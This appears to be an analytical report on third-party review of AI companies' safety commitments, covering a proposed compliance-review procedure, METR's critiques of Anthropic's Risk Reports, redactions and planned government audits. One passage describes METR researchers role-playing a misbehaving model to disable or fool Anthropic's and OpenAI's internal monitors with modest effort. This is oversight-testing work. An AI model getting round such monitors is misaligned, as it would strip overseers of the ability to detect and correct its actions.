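Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, then releases a model and reports a score of 48. SaferAI would give the company credit for a clear threshold, and a study of disclosures would count the published result in its favor. Neither assessment would show whether staff ran the test once or ran it five times and reported the lowest score, or whether the company would have delayed the model if it had scored 52.

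Only internal records and the people involved could answer those questions. A promise describes what should happen, and the company may break it. Disclosures are closer to what happened, but the company chooses what to include and usually writes them after the decision. Companies also know what the raters are looking for, so the easiest way to improve a score is often to publish another document.

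A company with strict but unpublished procedures would score badly in all three studies, while one that published excellent procedures and ignored them would score well until someone discovered this. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, found that outside checks of compliance remain limited.

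Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on what they changed because of it. That would help, but the information would again come from the company itself.

### How a compliance review would work

A third-party compliance review compares what a company promised with confidential evidence of what it did. To assess a launch, the reviewer would need to take roughly these steps.

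1. **Establish the promise.** The reviewer takes the version of the policy that was in force when testing began and lists everything it required for this model. The company explains in writing how it interprets any unclear requirement. If OpenAI had done this before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the dispute over long-range autonomy would have come up before the launch.

2. **Get the records.** These include the launch plan from before the tests, the complete test results, the safety staff's recommendation and any messages about changing the date, features or users. The reviewer should choose what to see, since a company could otherwise hand over only the records that help its case.

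3. **Check them.** The reviewer repeats some of the tests and interviews staff, including any who objected to the release.

4. **Judge each requirement separately.** For each one, the reviewer decides whether the company met it, failed to meet it or left too little evidence to tell. The reviewer also records whether the launch plan changed after a safety finding, because a company can comply with a policy that never affected its plans.

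5. **Let the company respond.** It can correct mistakes and ask the reviewer to remove secrets, but it cannot change the conclusions.

6. **Publish the result.** The reviewer says where the company removed something and whether the missing material mattered.

Some of these steps are already standard in METR's work, but METR has not published a review of this kind for a single launch. Its reviews have mostly tested companies' arguments about risk.

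### What METR disputed in February's Risk Report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little danger of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts that conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic's existing tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was that this was unlikely, defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

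Five employees initially gave other answers. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 of the 16 participants had put the chance below 50%. It also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged low answers, since one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

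More fundamentally, METR objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR said a model could speed up progress enormously without doing that, for example by carrying out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the original Risk Report. It was persuaded by later evidence that Anthropic did not have when it released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right, but the Risk Report did not justify it, and a company that relies on a weak survey could easily be wrong about a more capable model.

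The review changed what Anthropic told the public, or at least what it planned to say. METR published a second version of the review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer. The review did not change the launch, because the model was already public when METR began its official review on 6 March. METR published its findings on 8 May, nine weeks later. That is longer than the gap between the releases of GPT-5.6 and Astra, so a review could begin on the day of one major release and finish after the next, unless the company agreed to wait for it.

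Anthropic could ask METR to remove sensitive information and could veto publication. It did neither, and METR does not appear to have been intimidated, since it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But readers would not learn of a review that a company had vetoed, so the published reviews could give too favourable a picture of all the reviews that took place. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

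### A second review, with most of the evidence removed

METR had much more access later in the year. It spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

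That number matters because the Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of a "highly capable" model also depends on doubling the rate of AI progress. METR's comparison differs slightly, because the policy's baseline is 2018 to 2024 and METR used a more recent period. But Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic appeared to have already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

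METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public report and the private version that METR read gave different impressions. The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement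 may have been an honest summary of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two, which outsiders would not have known if METR had not read the longer version.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether that material had mattered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks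 that worried METR.

His argument is reasonable, but it also gives the company a reason to remove almost anything informative. Another reviewer with the same access, such as a government institute, could check METR's conclusions without publishing the evidence. But a reviewer with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

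### Reviewers inside the companies

Some of METR's work does not depend on a company's written account. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reviewed companies rather than individual releases, examining the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking its monitors while playing the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But they could not see the researcher's notes, which would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October, METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.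 Unlike ratings of frameworks, these tests provide evidence of what a safeguard does.

McCandlish said that the evaluators Anthropic agreed to embed in September are separate from METR's assessment. He presented METR's work as an example of why such evaluators are useful, but did not say what the embedded evaluators may see or publish. Those terms will determine how much they can establish about a launch. An evaluator who sees only test results could confirm that a model had crossed a threshold. To find out whether this affected the release, the evaluator would also need to read the launch plan and attend the launch review, or at least see its record. Anthropic would then have to let the evaluator publish an unfavourable conclusion without a veto.

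METR tests some models before release, and it published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on the day the model launched. It can influence a company's launch decision if it finds a problem in time. But none of its published work shows outsiders how that decision was made, including how executives weighed the test results against the planned release date.

### The audits that governments want

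Governments have begun to call for outside auditors. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord, and a company that signed could show its auditor the records of a launch or could limit the audit to whether the right committees exist and meet regularly.

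California's registry of auditors addresses the separate problem of finding someone qualified. A registry can help exclude reviewers who lack expertise or depend too heavily on the company that pays them. Being listed does not by itself entitle an auditor to read a company's launch plans.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit would normally take place after the launches it covers, so the auditor would have to reconstruct each release decision. That is possible if the company keeps its original plans and the safety staff's recommendations, and if the auditor has a right to see them. If the company made the decision in an undocumented meeting, the auditor would have little more than the published framework and the system card.
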